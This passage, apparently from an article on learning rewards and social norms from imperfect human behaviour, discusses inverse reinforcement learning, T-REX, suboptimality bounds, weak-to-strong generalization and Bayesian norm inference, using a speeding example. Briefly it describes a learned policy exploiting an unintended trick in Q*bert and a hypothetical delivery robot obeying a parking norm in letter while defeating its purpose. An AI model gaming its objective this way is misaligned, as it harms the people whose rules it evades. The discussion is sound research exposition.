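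This mistake is especially likely with tolerated exceptions, because the camera often can't record what excuses them. For example, it records a car going 58 but not the injured child on the back seat.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information must be missing if the people were acting almost optimally, but they don't try to recover it. They first fit one reward function to all the recorded behaviour and hold it fixed. Then, for each recorded episode, such as one patient's stay, they find the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the recorded actions look optimal. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing, and their location shows where it would have mattered.

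In one simulated navigation task, a hidden fact determined whether the traveller turned left or right at a central point. Ordinary IRL predicted 68% of the actions there correctly, and the adjusted model predicted more than 99%. The average adjustment was 1.2 in this task and 2.7 in a task with two independent hidden facts.

The researchers also used hospital records of how clinicians treated low blood pressure in intensive care. When the learner saw only the time, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that barely predicted treatment lowered it only to 13.6, but with all 14 recorded clinical variables it dropped to 5.6. The remaining adjustment may represent things that clinicians noticed at the bedside but didn't record. It may also represent their mistakes, which the method can't detect because it assumes they made almost none.

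That assumption is reasonable for specialists whose judgement we trust, but much less so for traffic, where the method would lead us to conclude that the man who is late for work had a good reason that the camera missed.

### How errors in the model spread

No error model will fit real drivers exactly. This mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour is called *misspecification*, and the worry is that a small mismatch could produce a badly wrong reward function.

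Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches with people's actual behaviour the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. If the learned reward function only has to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever pattern their other mistakes follow. If the reward function has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. The model that assumes people behave optimally tolerates no mismatch.

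An automated car that only has to choose a speed can therefore use a rougher error model than a monitor, which has to compare bad options with worse ones. But the rougher model still works only if the best action is also the most common. That condition fails if drivers value keeping to the limit but most drift up to 58 without thinking.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the world works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They found that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two have little in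 common. In the 2023 paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to nearly correct policies.

For example, suppose a reward function gives a driver 1,000γ points for reaching a certain junction and takes away 1,000 points when she leaves it one step later. If her discount factor is γ, the later loss is discounted to 1,000γ points, so it cancels the gain. The two have no effect on her driving, so no footage can show whether they are part of her reward function. With a slightly different discount factor, they don't quite cancel. The amounts could just as well be millions of points, so the difference can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

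Errors in the observed behaviour can cause similar problems. A Boltzmann-rational driver who barely prefers 50 to 58 and one who barely prefers 58 to 50 both choose almost at random, so their footage looks nearly the same. But they rank the two speeds in opposite orders, so their reward functions are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, has pairs like this.

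One reply is that mixing up two drivers who hardly care is not a serious error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) obtains more favourable bounds and measures error by the numerical difference between reward functions, which is small for these two drivers. Skalse and Abate object that numerically close reward functions can still rank policies in opposite order. They add that the bounds assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. Many of the bounds also require a technical condition, strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

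Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, and suggest that an engineer might avoid some of the bad cases by limiting which reward functions the system considers. A system that considers only speed, following distance and time lost cannot wrongly infer large rewards at junctions. But it also cannot learn the true reward function if drivers care about something else.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more reassuring result for experts who are only slightly mistaken. They assume that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves as if pursuing a reward function close to the true one. The system learns from demonstrations in several environments and then acts on the reward function it has inferred. Its loss in any of those environments is at most a constant times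 the sum of an estimation error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the expert's own loss from being mistaken, which no number of demonstrations removes. So with enough data, the system is guaranteed to do roughly as well as the expert.

The result covers a slightly wrong β, because an expert with a higher β than the system assumes behaves just like one with the assumed β and slightly larger rewards. It may not cover the driver who underestimates her stopping distance, because Villin and colleagues require the same nearby reward function to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. It is hard to see what small change in her values would explain her braking on both dry roads and ice.

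### Learning the error model and checking it

Engineers could avoid choosing an error model if the system learned one from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated demonstrators, but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over assuming Boltzmann noise as very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed the small gain to their neural network, which was a more brittle planner than an exact algorithm. Chan and colleagues gave their learners the correct bias and exact planning in the small worlds to see how much better a learner could do.

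An error model's predictions can show that it is wrong but not that it is right, since one of Shah and colleagues' networks predicted behaviour well while learning almost nothing about rewards. To test a fitted model, an engineer can simulate traffic from it and look for patterns in the real traffic that the simulation lacks. Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. Boltzmann noise, for example, implies that drivers make a mistake less often when it loses them more reward. If as many drivers drive at 58 outside the school when children are going home as on the empty road beyond it, then either the noise model is wrong, as most people would suspect first, or the drivers don't mind endangering children.

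A second check is to repeat the inference with a different error model. When 62 of the 100 drivers drove at 58, allowing for inattention reversed the conclusion, so we cannot tell what the drivers value from their speeds alone. It could help to have evidence about their attention, such as how quickly the drivers at 58 react when a ball rolls into the road.

Benac and colleagues' adjustments can show where to look for missing facts. If cars in apparently identical conditions behave very differently at one bend, someone can go there and check for something the camera didn't record. If they find nothing, driver error becomes a more likely explanation.

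Simulations can also show how much harm a particular wrong assumption would do. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback. In one of its tests, simulated people give demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the learner assumes β = 10. The test scores the resulting policy on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (nearly optimal behaviour). In theory, a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies when data are unlimited, but a test like this measures the harm when data are limited.

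The most direct check is to give people tasks whose reward function the engineer already knows and see whether the system can infer it from their behaviour. Unlike the other checks on human data, this tests the inferred reward itself. But it covers only the mistakes people make on those tasks, and a driver who knows she is on a test track probably pays more attention than she does on the way home.

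The engineer should also test the final policy. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared models of human behaviour for training robots in highway driving and in handing over objects. No measure of a model's quality consistently predicted which models would produce better robot policies. Even when the researchers tested policies against a particular model, the policy trained with that model did not always perform best. An automated car trained among the most realistic simulated drivers may therefore not perform best on the road.

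## Learning to do better than the people observed

A machine that knew what people wanted could often do it better than they can. But because most IRL methods treat demonstrators as nearly optimal, a machine that learns from poor drivers ends up driving poorly too. To do better, it needs extra information about their errors. An engineer can rank the demonstrations, declare how far each demonstrator may fall short, or count on different people's mistakes to cancel out. (Whether a machine ought to outdo people is a separate question.)

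### Ranking poor demonstrations

Suppose the camera on our street records three trips, at 70, 66 and 62 km/h, and the residents rank them from worst to best in that order. None of the trips is good, but the ranking shows how to do better. A reward function that falls as speed rises would explain the ranking, and a car that maximised it would drive more slowly than any of the three drivers.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built an algorithm called T-REX on this idea. A neural network gives a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and R is the total over the whole demonstration. If demonstrations i and j have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, T-REX models the probability that j ranks above i as

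P(j above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs. If the network gives the better trip a total of 2 and the worse trip 1, P is 73% and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, P is 27% and the pair adds 1.31. The formula for P is the Boltzmann formula again, but it now models noise in the ranking instead of the driving, so the demonstrators don't have to drive well. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns as much of the learned reward as possible.

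Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to run as far as they could, and on eight Atari video games. The demonstrations came from a program that was still learning each task, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. In the poorest set of demonstrations for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best run covered a distance of 3.7. T-REX learned from that set to cover 15.1, and a program trained on the true reward covered 15.9. In the Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game and beat the best of them in seven of the eight games.

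The researchers then replaced the true ranking with one from paid online workers, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. The table shows the average scores from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX with workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
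| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the workers' ranking, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It also beat the best of a set of novice human players in three of five games, using rankings based on the players' true scores.

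The failures are more relevant to the street. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the huge score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In both games, the network learned to reward something that correlated with a higher rank in the demonstrations but was a poor guide beyond them. The residents' ranking of 70, 66 and 62 is consistent with 50 being the best speed, but it is equally consistent with slower always being better, down to a standstill. To distinguish between the two, somebody would have to rank a few trips that are too slow.

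The ranking also depends on a normative assumption, because it has to come from someone who knows what counts as better. Brown and colleagues tried replacing it with time order, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones, and got results comparable to the true ranking on most of the robot tasks. That might work for a driver new to the street who is learning where the children cross. But if she starts at 50 and drifts up to 58 as she gets used to the road, the system will treat this bad habit as an improvement.

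A later algorithm, D-REX, copies the demonstrator, adds different amounts of noise to the copy, and ranks the noisier versions lower. This could teach a car to hold its lane, but adding noise to a habit of driving at 58 doesn't show that the habit is bad. Kim and colleagues describe two further limits of ranking methods. The theory behind these methods gives a condition for improving on the demonstrators but doesn't guarantee finding the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal. The methods also need one demonstration to be better than another, so they can't compare two drivers who are equally good at different things.

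### Bounding how far each person falls short

Kim and colleagues propose a method for learning from imperfect demonstrators. An engineer specifies an upper bound ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which is how far their behaviour falls short of optimal under a given reward function. The system then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's gap is within their bound.

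To state this precisely, let d(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later moments counting less. The reward that the policy obtains is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a) over all situations and actions. The rewards r(s, a) cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of ε. If demonstrator k has shares dₖ and bound εₖ, the *feasible reward set* is

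{r : gap(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k}

For example, suppose three drivers each divide their time equally between passing a school, a crossing and a sharp bend. Each driver speeds at a different one of these places and slows down at the other two. At each place, slowing down is actually worth 0.3 more than speeding, so each driver has a gap of 0.1. The engineer declares ε = 0.1 for everyone.

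A false reward function might favour speeding at the school by 0.3 but be correct about the other two places. It would make the driver who speeds at the school perfect, so her behaviour can't rule it out. But the other two drivers slow down at the school and speed somewhere else, so it would give each of them a gap of 0.2, and the system discards it. The three drivers together rule out this error, although none of them drives well everywhere. The system would still keep a reward function that favours speeding at the school by 0.2 and slowing down elsewhere by 0.1, because it leaves every driver within the bound.

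Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when some reward function still in it would give the new demonstrator a gap larger than her bound. The set is certain to shrink if her bound is smaller than the share of her time she spends on situation-action pairs not yet observed, divided by the number of pairs already observed. A driver who has a loose bound and does what everyone else does may not shrink the set.

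The paper also gives two guarantees about how much error can remain if the declared bounds are true. It measures the error as the truly optimal policy's largest gap under any reward function left in the set. The first guarantee is that this error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average bound. The second doesn't need anybody to be close to optimal, but it needs demonstrators varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward function. For each such function, there must be a demonstrator who is near her bound under some correct reward function and falls further behind the optimal policy under the wrong one. That puts her over the bound, so the system discards the wrong function. A finite number of demonstrators is enough.

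Kim and colleagues also construct two cases in which other methods keep a large error even though the first guarantee makes the error of the feasible set as small as one likes. In one, a good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many bad ones always take the worse. A method based on Boltzmann noise can give the bad demonstrators a lower β, but enough of them will still outweigh the good one. In the other, T-REX learns from a perfect demonstrator, two mediocre ones and a bad one. The ranking places the first three above the bad one but does not compare them to each other. Two comparisons then support the action the mediocre pair prefer and only one supports the best action, so T-REX puts all the reward on the wrong action.

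These cases show that the other methods can fail badly, but they somewhat favour bounds. In each, someone has already declared the good demonstrator perfect or nearly so. In the second case, T-REX would have had more information if the ranking had also placed her above the mediocre pair.

The experiments are a harder test, because most of the demonstrators were poor. In the first experiment, simulated travellers crossed a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 portals that could move them to another square. When each traveller understood only one portal, the new method's error fell from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with twenty, while the noise-based method's error hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new traveller understood one more portal than the last, until the final one understood them all, the new method's error fell to 0.002 and the noise-based method's to 0.330.

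In the second experiment, a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" wherever a problem needed another. The trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The noise-based method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

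This second result probably makes the method look better than it is. Many reward functions usually remain in the feasible set, and the system chooses the one that most favours the demonstrators over some baseline behaviour known to be worse. Here the baseline was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, so the system had an example of exactly the mistake the demonstrators made, whereas real drivers' mistakes aren't labelled in this way.

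### Where the bounds would come from

An engineer could set bounds for real drivers using crash records, driving tests, or test-track tasks whose reward function is known. But a bound limits how much of the true reward a person misses, so the engineer must already know something about the true reward, which is what the system is meant to find.

Setting a bound too low or too high can cause errors. If the engineer declares 0.05 for the three drivers instead of 0.1, the system discards the true reward function, because all three drivers exceed the bound under it. If the engineer declares 0.2, the system readmits a reward function that favours speeding in all three places, because each driver slows down in two of them and so has a gap of exactly 0.2. The engineer gets no warning in the first case, because the basic set never becomes empty. It always contains reward functions with the same value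 everywhere, which make everyone optimal and so satisfy any bound.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest tuning them. An engineer would start with loose bounds and gradually tighten them while checking the system's performance on validation data. This requires some cases where the right answer is known. Both experiments used ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator and still worked, which is slightly reassuring, though both were simulations in which the researchers had built in the correct answers.

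The method can combine the good habits of different drivers, but it can't correct a bad habit that they all share. Suppose every driver on our street always does 58. Under a reward function that favours 58, they are all perfect. An upper bound on how bad people are can't exclude that function, however accurate the bound is, because it allows people to be perfect. Even if a few drivers sometimes do 50, the rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions still tends to favour 58, because doing 58 is what most distinguishes these drivers from a car that picks its speed at random.

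### Letting mistakes cancel out

Averaging doesn't require anyone to rank or grade the demonstrators. If three people answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. The chance of this is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6%. This chance falls further with more people.

The calculation depends on people making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of questions, perhaps because a van hides the sign from all of them, and that other, independent mistakes bring each person's error rate to 15%. The majority of three people is then wrong about 11% of the time, and the majority of a thousand would still be wrong on the 10% of questions where everyone makes the same mistake.

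A model trained only to imitate can take such a vote without being designed to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games, using an online database of about a billion games. The model gives each possible move a probability. At a *temperature* of 1 it plays moves with those probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0 it plays only the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 performs only as well as the average of the players it imitates, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature it plays the move with the most support among the players, which amounts to a majority vote.

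One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to 0, both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where weak players might blunder, but in different ways. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with noise added, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 with noise added. They claim only that the models remove errors, not that the models find ideas no human player would have had.

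In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model still answered over 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer only had to be more common than any single wrong answer, and the experts' random errors were scattered over many wrong answers. Real people often make similar errors. For example, nearly all the drivers who speed on our street drive at around 58.

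Abreu and colleagues point out that voting fails when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, as they often do. A model can still do better than any one source if people write mostly about what they know, because experts then supply most of the data on each subject. In the paper's simulations, accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas. In traffic, too, the people who know a place may sometimes supply most of the data on it. At three in the afternoon, most of the cars outside the school might belong to parents, who know where the children run out. But a model would learn caution there only if the parents are more careful than other drivers, and parents who are running late may not be.

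### Weak teachers and strong students

A learner can sometimes do better than its only teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained large language models on answers from much smaller and less accurate ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), presents this as an analogy for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. On language tasks, the large models often did considerably better than their teachers. With an extra training term related to the large model's confidence, GPT-4 came close to matching the earlier GPT-3.5, although its teacher was only as good as GPT-2.

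The results were worse on the tasks most like learning what people accept. On chess puzzles, students recovered less of their potential as the gap between student and teacher widened. On the third task, predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, students improved little on their teachers.

Later theory explains the gains by what the student fails to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reviews a result for idealised settings:

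student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − remainder)

The misfit is how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's after training. If the teacher's error is 0.15, the misfit 0.06 and the remainder 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.10. But a student that disagrees with its teacher isn't necessarily right. Results of this kind often assume that the student can represent the true answer, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the gain also depends on the student being unable to fit the teacher's mistakes.

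Researchers are still studying what keeps a student from learning its teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposals, such as a more capable student, stronger penalties on complexity, and stopping training before the student learns the teacher's errors. It argues for constraining training tightly enough to exclude the errors but loosely enough for the student to learn the correct pattern. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. A teacher who makes many erratic mistakes could be more useful than one who makes a few systematic ones.

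Another approach is to try to identify the bad answers before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as deciding which of the weak teacher's answers to believe. It notes that students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that a teacher's confident mistakes can make the student fail completely when conditions differ from those in training.

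This kind of filtering is unlikely to remove speeding. A student may fail to learn a mistake that follows no pattern, such as one driver's swerve on one afternoon, but "drive at 58 when the road is dry" is a simple pattern. It may well be easier to learn than the residents' norm, which has exceptions for the school, the weather and the traffic.

### When nearly everyone speeds

The typical driver in our earlier example stayed at or below 50 on only 20 trips out of 100. If a car follows the majority of three such drivers, who choose independently, it exceeds 50 on about 90 trips out of 100. With a hundred drivers, it exceeds 50 on practically every trip. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, so if the norm is 50, the car would comply less often than any of the drivers it learned from. Averaging their speeds wouldn't help, because the average is also well above 50.

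The car would still drive better than these people in some ways. One driver brakes late because she is thinking about dinner, and another drifts towards the kerb while he looks for a house number, but they rarely make these mistakes at the same moment, so the car would make neither. It would pass the school smoothly and in the middle of its lane, but it would copy the drivers' speed and hold a steady 58.

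## Inferring shared rules from people who sometimes break them

The car that copied the majority drove at a steady 58 because it had learned only from what drivers do. The people on the pavement also have expectations of drivers, and most drivers know roughly what these are, even if they ignore them. A system could try to infer those shared expectations directly, treating each driver as someone with their own goals who may or may not be following a rule that everybody knows.

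### How a norm differs from a reward function

A person's reward function scores everything that person might do, whereas a norm is shared by a group and often only prohibits certain actions. The norm against blocking a neighbour's drive, for example, rules out one place to park but doesn't rank the others. A system that follows norms therefore still needs a goal from somewhere else, and the norms limit how it may pursue that goal.

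Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on simulated demonstrators described earlier, makes a case for learning norms in his post "Following human norms". According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, machines will learn what to do through ordinary progress in AI, so safety research could concentrate on what they must not do. Learning norms may be easier than learning what people value, since people learn norms quite well. Relying on norms also resembles how societies already restrain their members, through shared rules that everyone is supposed to follow.

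Shah concedes that following norms is a weaker standard than acting on people's values. Powerful AI could change the world so quickly that new norms are needed, and a system that only follows existing norms may not be able to create or adapt them. A capable system can also follow a norm while defeating its purpose. We let people say almost anything that interests their listeners, and this does little harm because most people can hold attention only so well. A machine that could hold anyone's attention indefinitely would comply with the same norm but could do more harm. Similarly, a delivery robot that has learned not to park across a drive, but earns more reward the closer it stops to the door, may stop across the drive and keep its motor running so that it counts as waiting rather than parking.

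Norms also can't be inferred from what people want. Demski points out in *Learning Normativity* that norms result from complex negotiations between people, so they need not maximise any set of values. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that societies work by getting people to behave in line with shared classifications of what is acceptable, not by giving everyone the same preferences or averaging them. Suppose a cyclist wants cars to leave two metres when they overtake, and a driver wants to leave half a metre. The average is 1.25 metres, but the norm may be 1.5 because a safety campaign once asked for that and everybody got used to it.

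A system also cannot work out the norms from what would be useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Drivers on our street might expect a raised hand from anyone they let through, and a newcomer could only learn this by watching.

### Surviving the first breach

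Many systems identify norms by inferring what a person did wrong after they are sanctioned. This works badly where nearly everyone complies, because sanctions are rare. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, propose learning from compliance instead. Their algorithm infers a person's goal, lists the other ways of reaching it, and compares them with what the person did. Actions that people always take on the way to a goal may be obligatory, and those they could have taken but didn't may be forbidden.

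Suppose drivers turning off our street can wait at the traffic lights or cut across the forecourt of a filling station on the corner. The first ten drivers all wait, so the algorithm lists cutting across as a possible prohibition. Then the eleventh driver cuts across, and the algorithm permanently adds the act to a list of things that are definitely not forbidden. A thousand more drivers could wait at the lights without changing the conclusion. One violation also rules out an obligation, because the algorithm starts with every obligation it can express and removes each one that somebody fails to meet.

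Oren and Meneguzzi repair this by keeping two counts for each possible rule. A driver who waits adds one to the count in favour of the prohibition, and a driver who cuts across adds one to the count against. The algorithm keeps the rule if the ratio of the counts exceeds a threshold. With 90 drivers waiting and 10 cutting across, the ratio is 9, so the rule survives a threshold of 4 but not one of 10. (For obligations, the published pseudocode only ever raises the count in favour, which is presumably an oversight.)

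Oren and Meneguzzi did not evaluate the version with thresholds. In an unpublished simulation of a road network, an earlier version recovered the places and manoeuvres that the rules required or forbade, but only when every simulated driver complied. It also produced many false obligations when it had few trips to learn from.

The more serious weakness is that counting doesn't consider whether people were tempted to do something in the first place. Hardly anyone drives through the filling station's car wash on the way to somewhere else, so under this method its absence from their routes would be overwhelming evidence that driving through it is forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in action costs create such false positives. A real prohibition can create them too, because if it closes the only road to a place, the place itself will look forbidden.

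### Rules that cost something to follow

Avoiding something is evidence of a rule only if people would otherwise have done it. *Constraint inference* accounts for this. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the system already knows what people are trying to achieve, such as a quick trip, and has to find out which places or actions are off limits. The system uses a Boltzmann-style model to calculate how often people would take each route if nothing were off limits. It then adds whichever constraint makes the observed trips most probable, and repeats this until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

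If unconstrained drivers would cut across the forecourt on a share m of their trips, a constraint against doing so makes each trip that avoids the forecourt 1/(1 − m) times as probable. If m is 60%, the evidence from ten drivers who all wait at the lights favours the constraint by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1. Unconstrained drivers might go through the car wash on only 0.1% of trips, so the same ten drivers provide evidence of just 1.01 to 1 for a constraint there.

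However, a hard constraint gives every forbidden route a probability of zero, so a single driver crossing the forecourt rules out the constraint, just as in Oren and Meneguzzi's first algorithm. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead attach a penalty to breaches, which makes them unlikely but not impossible. Suppose the penalty cuts the share of drivers who cross the forecourt from 60% to 5%. If nine drivers wait and one cuts across, the evidence still favours the constraint by (0.95/0.4)⁹ × 0.05/0.6, or about 200 to 1. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, relax the requirement by looking for constraints that people satisfy on average over a trip.

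All of these methods depend on knowing what people want apart from the constraint. A constraint inferred this way may also not be a norm. Drivers might avoid the forecourt because there is a chain across it or a bump that is bad for the suspension. Reproaches help tell the difference, because people don't reproach a driver for hitting a bump.

### Weighing compliance and reproach

A Bayesian learner compares how probable its observations would be with and without a norm. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether people on our street expect drivers to stop for anyone waiting at the kerb. There is no marked crossing, and some drivers would stop out of kindness even without such a norm. The engineer assumes the following probabilities.

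| Observation | If the norm exists | If it doesn't | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver stops | 80% | 30% | 8/3 |
| A driver doesn't stop | 20% | 70% | 2/7 |
| Someone reproaches a driver who didn't stop | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Nobody reproaches a driver who didn't stop | 70% | 98% | 5/7 |

The engineer starts with even odds that the norm exists and watches ten drivers. Six stop and four don't, which multiplies the odds by (8/3)⁶ × (2/7)⁴, or about 2.4, and raises the probability from 50% to 71%. A passer-by shouts at one of the four drivers who didn't stop, and nobody reacts to the other three. This multiplies the odds by 15 × (5/7)³, or about 5.5, and raises the probability to 93%.

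The driver who got shouted at was therefore stronger evidence of the norm than any driver who complied with it. The lack of a reaction also matters, since the probability would have fallen to 38% if nobody had reacted to any of the four.

The result depends heavily on how people are assumed to behave without the norm. If 60% of drivers would stop out of kindness rather than 30%, the same six stops and four failures lower the probability of a norm from 50% to 26%, because many drivers would have stopped anyway. As with an error model, the system can't learn this assumption entirely from watching people, because they may already be subject to the norm. The calculation also treats the ten drivers as independent. If the four who didn't stop were driving bumper to bumper, they are closer to one observation than to four.

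The same method can find tolerated exceptions if someone includes them among the candidate rules. Suppose the three drivers who escaped reproach each had a lorry close behind, and the road behind the other seven was clear. Under the rule "stop unless someone is close behind you", those three broke nothing, so their driving and the lack of reproach are what we would expect without any norm. The evidence favours this rule over no norm by (8/3)⁶ × 2/7 × 15, or about 1,500 to 1, compared with 13 to 1 for the rule without the exception. A more complicated rule should have a lower prior probability, or the system could excuse any breach by inventing an exception for it. But here the plain rule would come out ahead only if its prior were more than a hundred times that of the rule with the exception.

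### Whether people reason like this

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether a model of this kind describes how people infer norms. They recruited 200 Americans online and gave them two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, while Casey watches and may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street in front of Darcy, who may object.

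Some participants estimated the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Others gave their conclusions, such as how likely it was that the norm existed once Casey had complained. Tan and Ong put the first group's estimates into several models and compared the results with the second group's conclusions. The models make different assumptions about how norms and people's own desires affect behaviour.

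| Model | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought the norm was less likely after the breach and more likely again after a reproach, as in the kerb example. They also thought that a norm would change what people do even if their desires stayed the same, which counts against the third model. The litter story supports the first model fairly clearly, but in the tray story a model without norms did just as well. Tan and Ong suggest that people's intuitive theories of norms may vary a lot. The difference between the stories may also come from the kind of norm, because a prohibition usually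 stops people doing something they want to do.

Participants presumably knew both norms already, so the study shows how people update their beliefs about familiar rules more than how a stranger discovers a new one. Tan and Ong also set descriptive norms aside, reasoning that anyone can learn them by observation.

### Newcomers in a simulated village

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) turned the idea into a working learner. It adds norms to a Markov game, which is the Markov decision process from the first section with several agents acting at once. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 otherwise. An agent's prior belief in a norm is the probability it assigns to everyone together complying at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the violation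 rate the agent tolerates.

The agents also mind breaking norms. With a single norm, an agent's reward becomes

R′ = R − P(norm) × C × violation

where C is the cost to the agent of a violation. An agent that is 70% sure of a rule and has a C of 10 therefore loses 7 points for breaking it. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms for certain and pursue their own rewards within them, with Boltzmann noise. When someone passes up an easy reward, belief in a norm against taking it goes up.

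The simulated village had apple fields and a river. Apples grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier, so somebody had to clean it. Three experienced agents practised five norms. For example, cleaners had to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and farmers had to pay them in apples. A newcomer watched the agents and had to find these five norms among 68 possible rules.

Within 300 steps the newcomer had learned most of the five norms that the others practised, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. On average it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the practised norms. But only 32% of the rules it was that sure of were norms the others practised. When the others practised just one norm, that share was 6%.

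Some of the extra rules were harmless because they followed from the real ones. For instance, an agent that must clean the river at 30% dirt must also clean it at 40%. The newcomer learned these redundant rules because it evaluated each rule separately, without accounting for whether another rule already explained the same evidence. Other errors were stranger. For example, the experienced agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer inferred that doing so was forbidden.

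A car that believed in a few imaginary prohibitions would only be overcautious, but a monitor that believed in them would raise false alarms.

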